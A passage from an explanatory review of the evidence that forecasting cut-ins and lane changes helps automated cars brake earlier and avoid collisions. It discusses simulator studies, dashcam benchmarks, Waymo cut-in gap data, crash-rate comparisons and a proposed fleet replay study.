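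This works well when a car gradually catches up with another, but a cut-in suddenly shrinks the gap. The table applies the model to the opening example with typical settings: a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s², comfortable braking of 2 m/s², a headway of 1.5 seconds and a stationary gap of 2 metres. With these settings, the desired gap is 128 metres. The third column gives the constant braking rate that would keep a 5-metre margin after a half-second delay.

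| Warning before the crossing | Gap at that moment | Constant braking needed | Initial braking under the IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | 4.6 m/s² | 96 m/s² |
| 1 s | 24 m | 2.1 m/s² | 42 m/s² |
| 3 s | 40 m | 1.0 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 5 s | 56 m | 0.7 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

No car can brake at 15 m/s², so the ego vehicle would brake at whatever limit its designers set. The required deceleration falls quickly as the car slows. It is so high partly because the IDM aims for a full following distance, not just 5 metres. Even so, a car that passes a forecast straight to the IDM could brake as if in an emergency when gentle braking would be enough, losing much of the comfort that early warning makes possible.

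### Keeping both outcomes open

A car can prepare for both outcomes instead of treating the forecast as certain. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review methods for this in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, with a motorway cut-in as one example. The planner prepares one path for a cut-in and another for no cut-in, identical up to a chosen branching time. The ego vehicle drives the shared part first, then chooses between the two after observing the target vehicle for longer.

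*RACP* (2024), a planning method of this kind, chooses the paths that minimise

total cost = cost of shared part + Σ p(outcome) × cost of the path for that outcome

An unlikely cut-in has little influence on the part of the plan that is the same whether or not the other car cuts in, but the planner still needs a workable path for it. Zheng and colleagues stress that both outcomes remain possible until the driver's intention is resolved, even if one is more likely. They suggest that the intention could be treated as resolved once the probability of one outcome exceeds a threshold such as 95 per cent. This works only if the forecast is calibrated for ordinary traffic.

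In the worked example, the closing speed is 10 m/s, the gap is 15 metres, and the ego vehicle may brake at up to 3.5 m/s². If it holds its speed, it must decide 0.9 seconds before the crossing to keep its 5-metre margin. A shared path gives it more time. If it gets a weak warning 3 seconds before the crossing and brakes at 1 m/s² while undecided, it can wait until half a second after the crossing, when it can see whether the target vehicle has entered the lane. If the target vehicle has stayed where it was, the ego vehicle has lost about 3 m/s.

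*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates this moment as the last time at which the car can still reach both paths, using maximum acceleration for the path that goes further and maximum braking for the shorter one. The method assumes that the other driver's intention is clear by the branching time. If the driver hesitated for longer, the car would have to choose a path without knowing that intention.

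Many planners also treat the other vehicles' movements as fixed, whatever the ego vehicle does. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates possible futures for all the vehicles jointly. For each candidate shared segment, it samples several continuations and searches for a plan that works across them. In principle, this kind of planner can account for a target vehicle that moves into the gap because the ego vehicle slowed down.

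### The first Alcalá test

Manzour and colleagues (2025) connected their predictor to a simulated ego vehicle in CARLA that followed the IDM. Without the predictor, the ego vehicle detected nothing ahead and sped up. The target vehicle then swerved left to avoid a slower vehicle and collided with the ego vehicle. With the predictor, the ego vehicle began to slow when the forecast for the target vehicle changed from lane keeping to a left lane change, and there was no collision.

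The researchers describe this one scene in detail and link to videos of others. They do not report how many scenes they ran, how often the car crashed with and without the predictor, or how hard it braked. The test shows that a forecast can prevent a collision, but not how often it would.

### Reactive driving, early braking and moving aside

Manzour and colleagues measured the response in more detail in the October 2026 tests, comparing three versions of the ego vehicle. In the simulation, the target vehicle approaches a slower vehicle in the right lane and pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The reactive version used the IDM and ignored the target vehicle until it entered the ego vehicle's lane. The other two used the forecast, one to brake early and one to change lanes.

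The forecast came about 2.5 seconds before the crossing. The reactive car started braking 0.97 seconds before it hit the target vehicle. The two predictive versions started braking about 3.5 seconds before that moment, and both avoided the collision. Except for the collision outcome and lowest TTC, the figures in the table cover the three seconds before the impact.

| | Reactive | Early braking | Moving aside |
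|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Lowest TTC | 0.015 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Peak deceleration | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Peak forward jerk | 11.9 m/s³ | 4.1 m/s³ | 1.1 m/s³ |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.13 m/s² | 0.13 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |
| Weighted RMS acceleration | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

The impact, which the table leaves out, produced a peak deceleration of 18.8 m/s². The low TTC of 1.3 seconds for moving aside may not have been dangerous, because TTC does not account for the sideways distance between the vehicles.

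Early braking reduced the peak deceleration by 31 per cent to 4.4 m/s², which is still more than twice the 2 m/s² that passengers might accept for an occasional cut-in. The car may have braked harder than necessary, since the worked example requires only 1.7 m/s² with 2.5 seconds of warning. The speeds and gap in the Alcalá scene may have been more demanding, but the paper does not list them or the IDM's settings. However, the lowest TTC was 3.9 seconds, which suggests that the car had plenty of room and fits the IDM's tendency to overreact when a gap suddenly shortens. A controller without this tendency might have braked more gently with the same warning.

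### Why comfort barely improved

Early braking improved the weighted comfort score from ISO 2631-1 by only 7 per cent, from 1.52 to 1.42 m/s². Both values fall where the standard's "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable" ranges overlap.

The comparison period partly explains this. The reactive car did not brake in the first two of the three seconds, so averaging over all three lowered its score, while the early-braking car was slowing almost throughout. The period also ends just before the crash, so it excludes the worst part of the reactive ride. Frequency weighting reduced the difference further. Without it, early braking lowered RMS acceleration by 21 per cent.

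Peak deceleration, the better measure for a single braking event, improved much more. Jerk fell by almost two thirds, to 4.1 m/s³, but was still about four times the cautious comfort limit.

Moving aside was much more comfortable by every measure except sideways motion. Its peak sideways acceleration of 0.53 m/s² was still within the range that the typical participant in the Delft simulator rated "good" or better.

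The researchers tested moving aside on a three-lane road where the ego vehicle had a free lane, but they tested reactive driving and early braking on two-lane roads. The comparison therefore shows the value of a forecast combined with a free lane, and some of the benefit may not come from the forecast. A reactive car that could also steer into a free lane might have done better than the one they tested. In heavy traffic, drivers are more likely to be stuck behind a slow vehicle, and the lane on the other side of the ego vehicle is less likely to be free.

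### A weak baseline

Much of the difference arises because the reactive car started braking late. The forecast came 2.5 seconds before the crossing, and the predictive cars braked 3.5 seconds before the reactive car's impact. If the predictive cars braked as soon as they had the forecast, the reactive car must have started braking at about the time of the crossing. Most human drivers in the 38 SHRP2 near-crashes had already braked by then.

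An ego vehicle could do better than this without a forecasting model. If the Alcalá target vehicle took about 1.4 seconds from its first sideways movement to the crossing, as in the Washington near-crashes, a car that braked at that movement would have gained up to 1.4 of the 2.5 extra seconds. The most useful missing comparison is therefore between a car that forecasts lane changes and one that promptly detects sideways movement. Forecasting would still allow gentler braking, but the first second of warning helps most, so detection alone might have prevented the collision.

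Another limitation is that Manzour and colleagues ran each version only three times and report one representative run of each. Even if a predictive version avoided the collision in all three runs, its true success rate in that scene could be as low as about 30 per cent. They also chose a scene in which the forecast was correct and early, and they had trained the predictor partly on CARLA scenes they created themselves. The tests include no missed lane changes or false alarms, and they report no effects on vehicles behind.

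### Changing only the warning time

*Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* covers far more cases. It calculates how adaptive cruise control responds to a cut-in, using settings fitted to commercial systems, and compares different warning times with the same controller. In the main comparison, the target vehicle enters up to 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle and up to 5 metres closer than the system's preferred distance. Combining 11 speed differences, 11 distances and 50 controller settings gives 6,050 cases for each warning time.

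The average collision probability was 10 per cent with a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds and no anticipation, and fell to 1 per cent with 0.6 seconds of anticipation. For the most aggressive cut-ins, the collision probability without anticipation was 80 per cent. In a separate series with a high-risk cut-in, the researchers varied the position and speed of the vehicle that the ego vehicle had been following. In the worst of these conditions, 0.3 seconds of anticipation reduced the collision probability by 80 per cent and 0.6 seconds by 91 per cent.

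Collisions were also more likely when the target vehicle braked after entering the lane. In one comparison with a 0.3-second delay, braking raised the collision probability from 19 to 82 per cent. Two seconds of anticipation was enough to keep the ego vehicle safe even in severe cases.

These results support early warning more strongly than the Alcalá tests do, but they depend on two favourable assumptions: the ego vehicle brakes as hard as its limit allows as soon as it is warned, and the warning is almost always correct. A car that braked this hard on every forecast would be dangerous to the vehicles behind it. The main comparison also had no collisions when the researchers removed the sensing delay, so the benefit there came from compensating for a delay of a few tenths of a second. Prompt detection of lane changes might provide much of the same benefit.

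Other simulations provide weaker evidence that early warning prevents collisions. In 33 simulated cut-in crashes, Wang and colleagues found that their method with manoeuvre prediction estimated a 20 per cent collision probability an average of 0.76 seconds earlier than a method without manoeuvre prediction. The ego vehicle did not respond, so the test measured warning time, not avoided crashes. *PredictionNet* (2021) reports that a driving policy trained with its traffic predictions outperformed ordinary adaptive cruise control in cut-ins, but the comparison changed the controller as well as the forecast. Raiyn claims a significant reduction in collision risk in simulated cut-ins but supports this with average TTCs instead of collision counts.

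### Autoware's cut-in test

A larger test of a complete driving system had a good result. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They based their simulated cut-ins on 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in each possible case, excluded the trivial and impossible cases, and selected 36 of the rest, favoring difficult ones. They ran each case three times.

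Autoware had no collisions in the 108 runs. In every run it was braking within 0.1 seconds of the target vehicle's first sideways movement, partly because the researchers bypassed its sensors and gave it the exact position of every vehicle. The test shows that a car with perfect information and a very quick response can handle these cut-ins, but the researchers did not test a version without prediction, so it is unclear whether forecasting before any sideways movement helps.

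The cut-ins were also slow. The ego vehicle was travelling at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), and the gap was less than 2 metres at the start of 82 runs. A car braking at the researchers' limit of 7.06 m/s² can lose only about 5 m/s of closing speed before it uses up a 2-metre gap. Closing speeds must therefore have been low in most of these runs, and reactive driving is often sufficient in such cases.

Autoware braked at an average of about 2 m/s² whether the situation required 0.1 m/s² or nearly 5. In 67 of the 108 runs, this was harder than necessary to keep half a metre between the vehicles. Half a metre is a very small margin, so aiming for more is reasonable, but a fixed response is still a poor use of a warning because it disturbs passengers and following traffic when the risk is small and may be too weak when the risk is large. Autoware took 14 to 15 seconds to return to 90 per cent of its original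 speed, which Liu and colleagues count as normal because human drivers take about 8 to 16 seconds.

The system did much worse in other situations. It passed only 6 of the 14 tests. Over about 3,500 simulated laps in mixed traffic, it crashed around three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Some crashes resulted from reactive driving. When another driver pushed into a roundabout without giving way, Autoware kept going until the other vehicle was in its path. An earlier response might have prevented some of these crashes.

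A wrong forecast also led Autoware to block the traffic behind it at a green light. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through the junction. Autoware stopped to let that car pass.

### When braking early changes the scene

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's response can affect the event it is responding to. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a case in which this led to a collision. The planner, also called PlanT 2.0, is a transformer that learned to drive in CARLA by imitating a rule-based expert. In one standard CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The planner learned to slow down before the parked car moved.

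The planner's apparent anticipation relied on misleading cues. The parked cars in that scenario are arranged in a unique way, so the planner could recognise the scenario without learning what makes a driver pull out. The researchers warn that such cues can also make the planner brake at random.

The collision happened because CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to decide when the parked car should pull out. When the planner braked early, the parked car waited longer, and the ego vehicle ended up closer to it than in any training example. The planner then accelerated into the parked car's path. To investigate this, Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle closer to the parked car in one recorded scene. At distances above 6 metres, the planner slowed as the gap shrank. Below 6 metres, it set a normal driving speed of 36 km/h.

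An open-loop test could have counted the early slowing as a correct forecast. The planner also had high benchmark scores, including a success rate of 84 per cent across 220 short routes. Part of the failure is specific to CARLA, where parked cars wait for a software trigger before pulling out. But a real driver may also delay pulling out when an approaching car slows, and a planner trained on one fixed sequence of events could respond badly. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend varying the timing of scenarios and the behaviour of the expert during training. The Alcalá researchers do not report varying the timing of their cut-in, and doing so would be a useful check on their results.

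An early response can also make a test much easier than intended. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recreated a highD cut-in with Apollo, another open-source driving system, driving the ego vehicle. The gap at the start of the cut-in was 7 metres in the recording but about 36 metres in the simulation, because Apollo had adjusted its speed in response to the other vehicle. The other vehicle still cut in as scripted. A real driver might have cut in sooner, or not at all, so the simulation cannot show how much safer the early response would have been on the road.

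### Collision rates, false alarms and following traffic

None of these studies tests the same controller with and without a working lane-change predictor in enough scenes to compare collision rates, while also measuring false alarms and effects on following traffic. The cruise-control study covers enough scenes but assumes the warning instead of generating it from a predictor. The Alcalá tests use a real predictor but report only a few runs.

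*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests more directly whether a forecast can prevent a collision. The researchers took simulated scenes that led to collisions and changed a driving model's internal predictions of what the surrounding vehicles would do. In one group of 43 cases, this prevented 28 collisions. It worked in 20 of 23 cases in which the car changed its route and 4 of 5 in which it slowed down, but in only 4 of 15 in which it had to speed up. The results show that better predictions can change what a car does and prevent collisions, but the researchers chose the changes knowing that a collision was coming, and the cases were not limited to cut-ins.

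Adding following traffic could reverse the result of a test that includes only the ego vehicle and the target vehicle. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) simulates a cut-in with a lorry behind the ego vehicle. The vehicle at the front brakes hard, and each vehicle behind it makes an emergency stop when its TTC falls below a threshold. The lorry has weaker brakes than the cars and runs into the ego vehicle. Earlier, gentler braking by the ego vehicle might have given the lorry more time, but braking early and too hard would make the rear-end collision happen sooner.

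A more informative comparison would test the same controller with each of three warnings: the target vehicle entering the lane, its first sideways movement, and a forecast. It would need many scenes in which the target vehicle has a reason to pull out but stays in its lane, because those scenes produce false alarms. Drivers behind the ego vehicle would have to react to it, and the target driver's decision would have to depend on the gap the ego vehicle leaves.

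## Evidence from road video and real traffic

Video of real roads avoids one weakness of the simulator tests, because real people decided when to change lanes. But every test on recorded video is open-loop, meaning that a warning can't change what the filming car did, so researchers have to infer whether it would have prevented a collision.

That inference depends on the gap, the closing speed and how hard the ego vehicle could brake, and a single camera measures distances and speeds poorly. The 38-event counterfactual study reconstructed the vehicles' paths before simulating a different response, but most video studies evaluate only the warning.

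### The Alcalá demonstration

Manzour and colleagues ran their 2025 model on real videos. In one clip they describe, a white car is driving straight ahead when the model predicts that it will move left. Three seconds later, the white car pulls out abruptly and hits the car that is filming. The researchers conclude that the filming car could have avoided the collision by reacting to the prediction.

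This is plausible because in the worked example, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, three seconds is enough for braking at 2 m/s² even with limited jerk. But the researchers give no gap or closing speed for the clip, and they did not simulate the filming car's response. The model also requires speeds and TTCs, which accident videos lack, and the researchers don't explain how they obtained them.

The clip shows that the model can give an early warning on real footage, but not how reliably it does so, because the paper gives no success rate over a set of videos. The clip also ends in a collision, so it cannot show how often the model would warn about a car that stayed in its lane.

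In the caption, the researchers describe the early forecast as a "safe" left lane change, but the change turned out to be risky. An ego vehicle that braked only for lane changes predicted to be risky might not have responded to the warning.

### Lane-change forecasts on PREVENTION

The usual test for camera-based forecasts is PREVENTION, a set of recordings made on Spanish roads in 2018. It contains 356 minutes of driving over 540 km, with labels for the start, middle and end of each lane change. *Video action recognition for lane-change classification and prediction of surrounding vehicles* (Biparva, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 90 per cent accuracy in predicting lane changes one to two seconds ahead.

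*PREVENTION*'s forecasting task requires a prediction before the middle of the vehicle's rear reaches the lane marking. The lane change is nearly half complete by then, so *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-video research, classes the task as late recognition instead of early anticipation. The 1.8-metre-wide car in the first section reaches that point one second after it begins to cross the marking. If Biparva's team measured their one to two seconds of warning back from that point, the warning comes at most one second before the car begins to cross.

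*Lane Change Detection of Surrounding Vehicles in Dashcam Videos* (Qiu, Brijs and colleagues, 2025), a review from Hasselt University in Belgium, covers studies published since 2019. Accuracy on the PREVENTION dataset ranged from 67 to 99 per cent for lane changes in general, and two methods scored 98 and 92 per cent on cut-ins alone. The studies chose and prepared their clips differently, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

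Most of the studies used clips cut around a labelled event, and many also marked the target vehicle in the model's input. A car on the road has neither the clip boundaries nor the marking. In one study, a model scored 99.3 per cent with the target vehicle marked and 84.8 per cent without the marking, although the two versions used different amounts of data. Some models that work without the marking can detect a cut-in but can't identify which vehicle is making it.

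As on highD, a model can have high accuracy and still miss many lane changes. A 2025 model by Chao and colleagues had an accuracy of 90.9 per cent but a recall of only 54.7 per cent on a test set in which more than 85 per cent of the clips contained no lane change.

Qiu and colleagues warn that good results on prepared clips may not hold for full-length video. They also criticise the field for not asking whether a detected lane change endangers the filming car. The PREVENTION dataset contains less than six hours of recordings, so researchers could run their models on all of it and report false alarms per hour.

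### How well people predict lane changes

Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020), in *The PREVENTION Challenge*, gave people a similar task. The 72 participants were students, staff, friends and relatives with an average age of 24, and 79 per cent had a driving licence. Each person watched 30 clips drawn at random from a pool of 794, ten each of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping. A red box marked one vehicle, and participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed it was about to change lanes.

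When they were right, they pressed the key an average of 1.20 seconds after the lane change began and 1.68 seconds before its midpoint. For the same 1.8-metre car, that is about 0.7 seconds before the crossing. In the worked example, an automated car warned then would have to brake at about 4 m/s².

The researchers counted a lane change as beginning when the driver switched on the turn signal or the vehicle's path began to change. Drivers signalled in 510 of the 615 lane changes in the pool, so many participants seem to have waited for more than the signal.

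Participants made an average of 1.85 mistakes on the ten lane-keeping clips, compared with 0.6 on each set of ten lane changes. They often pressed the key when a vehicle only moved slightly within its lane. Those who waited longer were more accurate, by about seven percentage points per extra second. The trade-off between early warnings and false alarms therefore applies to people as well as to the models.

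Quintanar and colleagues conclude that people cannot systematically anticipate lane changes. The result fits the 38 near-crashes, in which drivers mostly braked just before the crossing, but it does not prove that there are no earlier signs. The participants were young, had only a front-camera view and were in no danger. They responded after the start of the lane change on average, so they may still have anticipated some of the lane changes. But they had only one vehicle to watch and knew that a lane change was likely, which should have made the task easier than driving.

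### Dashcam collision benchmarks

Dashcam benchmarks contain real emergencies, which PREVENTION mostly lacks. In *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) published 1,500 clips from cameras made by their company, Nexar. Half show ordinary driving, 400 show collisions and 350 show near-collisions. The task is to predict whether the filming car is about to have a collision or near-collision, whatever the cause.

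The separate test set has 1,344 clips of about ten seconds. The dangerous clips end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. At each of these times, a model is scored by average precision, which measures how well it ranks dangerous clips above ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The dataset has labels for weather, lighting and road type but not for manoeuvres, so it cannot be used to score lane changes separately. The tests at longer times before the event also leave out the most sudden events. Moura and colleagues cut a clip 1.5 seconds before the event only if their annotators could already recognise the danger by then, so the score of 0.92 at 1.5 seconds does not cover collisions that they could not see coming that early.

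For *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), also at Nexar, had ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates watch 726 events and mark when they would have taken defensive action. The median mark was 1.70 seconds before the collision, and 90 per cent fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds before it.

Two older models gave much longer average warnings on the Nexar test, 9.1 and 9.8 seconds, because they raised the alarm almost as soon as a clip of about ten seconds began. Their average precision was 0.48 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Goldshmidt's team regard their own model's average of 3.9 seconds as more realistic, but it is more than twice the human median, and some of those alarms were probably premature too.

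Older benchmarks have other faults. The Nexar team checked three of them and found that between 40 and 92 per cent of the accidents did not involve the filming car. Models trained on such footage can learn to warn of a crash two lanes away. In another dataset, CCD, most of the accident videos are poor-quality YouTube clips, while the videos of ordinary driving are high quality. *VAGNet* (2026) attributes the scores above 99 per cent on CCD to this difference, since a model can tell the two groups apart by video quality without recognising danger.

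Nexar's newer model, BADAS-2.0, was trained on 178,500 labelled videos. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) reports average precision of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92 at the three times. The model wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of ordinary clips, down from 10.9 per cent for its predecessor. Each forecast used two seconds of video, so the same error rate in continuous driving would mean about 80 false alarms an hour. The real number should be lower, because even the "ordinary" clips were recordings triggered by sudden braking or acceleration, and successive false alarms would often have the same cause.

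The team also tested the model on 888 clips of rarer situations. The model warned before 91.3 per cent of the events, by an average of 1.31 seconds. In the "passing/overtaking" group, which is the closest to cut-ins, it detected every event and warned an average of 1.47 seconds ahead. Judging by the percentages for the other versions of the model, this group seems to contain only about 30 events, so the true detection rate could be as low as 88 per cent. The group also combines cut-ins with other overtaking accidents.

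*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) reports a similar average warning time of 1.29 seconds on the Nexar test, with false positives limited to 10 per cent. The researchers had to assume that danger began two seconds before every event, because the test clips don't have labels showing when it began.

| Test | Average warning | Counted back from | False alarms | Separate score for lane changes? |
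|---|---|---|---|---|
| People watching PREVENTION | 1.68 s | Middle of the lane change | 1.85 mistakes in 10 lane-keeping clips | Yes |
| People watching dashcam collisions | 1.70 s (median) | Collision | Not reported | No |
| BADAS-2.0, rarer situations | 1.31 s | Collision or near-collision | 4.6% of ordinary clips in the Nexar test | Only an overtaking group |
| *Progressive Risk Estimation*, Nexar test | 1.29 s | Collision or near-collision | Limited to 10% | No |

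The third column matters as much as the second. In the worked example, the target vehicle crosses the marking 1.5 seconds before the collision, so a warning 1.31 seconds before the collision would come about 0.2 seconds after the crossing. A car with a half-second delay before braking would then have to brake at about 6 m/s² to avoid contact. These models could help prevent collisions in an emergency, but their average warning comes too late for gentle braking in a cut-in like this one.

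### Do drivers cut in closer to automated cars?

The fourth premise of the argument for early warning is that other drivers' reactions do not cancel its benefit. A common worry is that people cut in closer to an automated car because they expect it to give way. Recorded traffic can test part of this because it shows how drivers respond to automated cars.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars with cut-ins ahead of nearby human-driven vehicles. It uses 25,906 scenes, each about nine seconds long, that Waymo's cars recorded.

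| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| How much faster it was than the vehicle behind (median) | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap was two metres shorter ahead of the Waymo car. When the researchers compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the median was still shorter ahead of the Waymo car, at 7.5 metres compared with 9.3. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo car.

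The last row weakens the case that these cut-ins were more dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues sometimes interpret it as a higher closing speed, but they calculate it as the speed of the vehicle cutting in minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so a positive value means the gap is growing. In 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the other vehicle was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo, so the TTC was not finite. In the remaining 61, the median TTC was 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for human-driven vehicles, a difference that was not statistically significant. The one cut-in the researchers describe in detail, where the TTC fell to 1.1 seconds, was not typical.

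Some of the measurements also look doubtful. The median smallest distance ahead of the Waymo car during the lane change is 12.1 metres, larger than the median gap on entry. That should be impossible if both measure the same distance and the smallest value covers the whole manoeuvre. The median lane change lasted only 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5, so some detected events may not have been full lane changes.

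Even if the two-metre difference is real, the Waymo car's behaviour may explain it better than other drivers' attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that the car's longer following distance may create the space for these cut-ins. They did not record the gaps drivers turned down, so they cannot tell whether drivers were more willing to accept a given gap ahead of an automated car. The dataset also dates from 2021, when most drivers had little experience of such cars.

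In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues (2022), which Alhuraish's team cite, drivers accepted smaller gaps when they interacted with an automated vehicle. This supports the worry more directly. Together, the two studies make somewhat closer cut-ins plausible, but the Waymo data do not show that these cut-ins are more dangerous.

Neither result settles the fourth premise, about what happens when the automated car slows early. A test would compare similar moments in which the car did and did not slow, and count how often the neighbouring driver then moved over. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two metres of extra space, but this could be partly self-defeating if larger gaps attract more cut-ins.

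### Cruise control that predicts cut-ins

For more than a decade, drivers have been able to buy a car that forecasts cut-ins. The Honda system described earlier was for the top version of the European CR-V, and *honda introduces intelligent adaptive cruise control* (2016), from the British motor industry's trade body, SMMT, confirms that Honda introduced it in 2015.

According to Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, a page from an owner's manual, the forecast works only when the car is travelling at about 80 to 145 km/h on a fairly straight, multi-lane road. The other vehicle must come from a slower lane, so a swerve from a faster lane is not covered. It must also be faster than the vehicle ahead of it and slower than the Honda. The opening example fits these conditions, with an ego vehicle at 119 km/h and a driver pulling out to pass a lorry.

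These restrictions are a sensible way to reduce false alarms, because they limit the forecast to situations where a driver has an obvious reason to pull out. They also mean that the system provides little information about city traffic or slow queues.

Evidence of its effect on safety is much harder to find. The abstract of *Introduction of intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control (i-ACC)* (2015), the technical paper on the system, states that earlier reactions increase safety but gives no crash figures. The announcement and the manual page give none either. The system's long presence on the market shows that a manufacturer considered cut-in forecasts good enough to sell, but it does not show that they prevent collisions.

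Insurance claims could provide a first test of the forecast, if the study compared similar drivers using cruise control with and without it. Simply comparing claims for the top version of a car with those for other versions would be misleading, because their buyers may drive differently and the forecast has no effect when cruise control is off.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless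 cars crash less often than people*.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In September 2026 it reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An earlier version of Waymo's safety page breaks down crashes in which an airbag inflated.

| Type of crash between vehicles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
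|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 23 | 3 |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 |
| Intersection | 241 | 12 |

The lateral group is probably the closest to lane-change crashes, and crashes in it were 87 per cent below the benchmark. With only three events, the true reduction could be from about 60 to 97 per cent, even if the benchmark is exact. The group includes crashes regardless of fault, so part of the difference may come from how Waymo's cars change lanes. If the ego vehicle hit the back of a car that had cut in, the collision could be counted as front-to-rear instead. Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about fast cut-ins on motorways.

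A newer analysis, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), gives a less clear picture of lane-change crashes. It compares the mix of crash types in reports from all US operators of automated driving systems with the mix for human drivers. This method needs no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

Jang found no consistent difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. Among crashes counted as serious because any vehicle was towed, the share for automated cars was 2.2 times the human share, but it was 0.34 times the human share when only the towing of the other vehicle counted. The definition matters because operators often tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

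The automated car was stationary at impact in 65 per cent of these sideswipes, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Many of these crashes were therefore very different from a motorway cut-in. Some of the automated cars may have stopped because they detected the other vehicle coming, and others may already have been waiting in traffic, but the figures do not separate the two cases.

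### Why a lower crash rate is not proof of anticipation

Many differences between a driverless car and a human driver, besides the car's forecasts, could reduce lane-change crashes. The car has sensors on all sides and does not get drunk or look at a phone. It may also drive more slowly, keep longer gaps, and take different routes.

Suppose a driverless fleet had three lateral crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 23. If the fleet would have had four with its lane-change forecasts switched off, forecasting prevented one crash and everything else prevented 19. If it would have had 18, forecasting prevented 15 and the rest prevented five. The published crash rates would be the same in both cases.

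The rear-end figures have a similar limitation. Needless braking on false forecasts should make other drivers hit an automated car from behind more often, but Waymo's cars are hit from behind at a lower rate than human-driven cars. That is reassuring about the car as a whole, but forecasts could still cause some rear-end crashes while other features prevent more.

### A study that could isolate the effect

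A company with a large fleet could replay its recorded cut-ins with prediction switched on and off. The previous section's comparison of three warnings (entry into the lane, first sideways movement and a forecast) would then use real scenes instead of invented ones. The study could work as follows:

1. Select cut-ins by what the target vehicle did, not by how hard the ego vehicle braked, to avoid the selection problem in SHRP2.
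2. Add many hours of ordinary driving to measure false alarms.
3. Start each replay several seconds before the first forecast, so that the ego vehicle's recorded response does not already affect the gap.
4. Run one version of the car for each warning, all with the same sensors and braking limits.
5. Repeat the test with different assumptions about whether the target driver takes a wider gap and how quickly the driver behind brakes.
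6. Count collisions, hard braking, needless braking per hour and close calls with following traffic.

The table shows what such a study might find, using invented figures.

| Version of the car | Collisions per 10,000 cut-ins | Needless braking per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the target vehicle to enter the lane | 40 | 1 |
| Responds to the first sideways movement | 12 | 5 |
| Acts on forecasts | 9 | 30 |

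Here the forecasting car has 31 fewer collisions than the reactive one, but prompt detection alone would have prevented 28 of them. The benefit of forecasting therefore depends on whether preventing the other three is worth 25 extra cases of needless braking per 100 hours. A study that compared only the reactive and forecasting cars would wrongly credit forecasting with preventing all 31.

The car also has to drive competently with prediction switched off. A planner designed to rely on forecasts could drive worse without them than a planner that never used them. The company would need to retune the other two versions, perhaps with longer following distances. It should also check that the version most similar to the car on the road reproduces what that car did in the recordings.

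Replays still depend on assumptions about how other drivers react, and only a road trial can test those directly. A company could randomly choose for each trip whether forecasts may trigger gentle braking, while leaving prompt detection and emergency braking on for every trip. Waymo's three lateral airbag crashes suggest that collisions would be too rare to compare, so the trial could measure how often hard braking followed a cut-in, how often neighbouring drivers moved into the gap, and how closely the vehicles behind approached.
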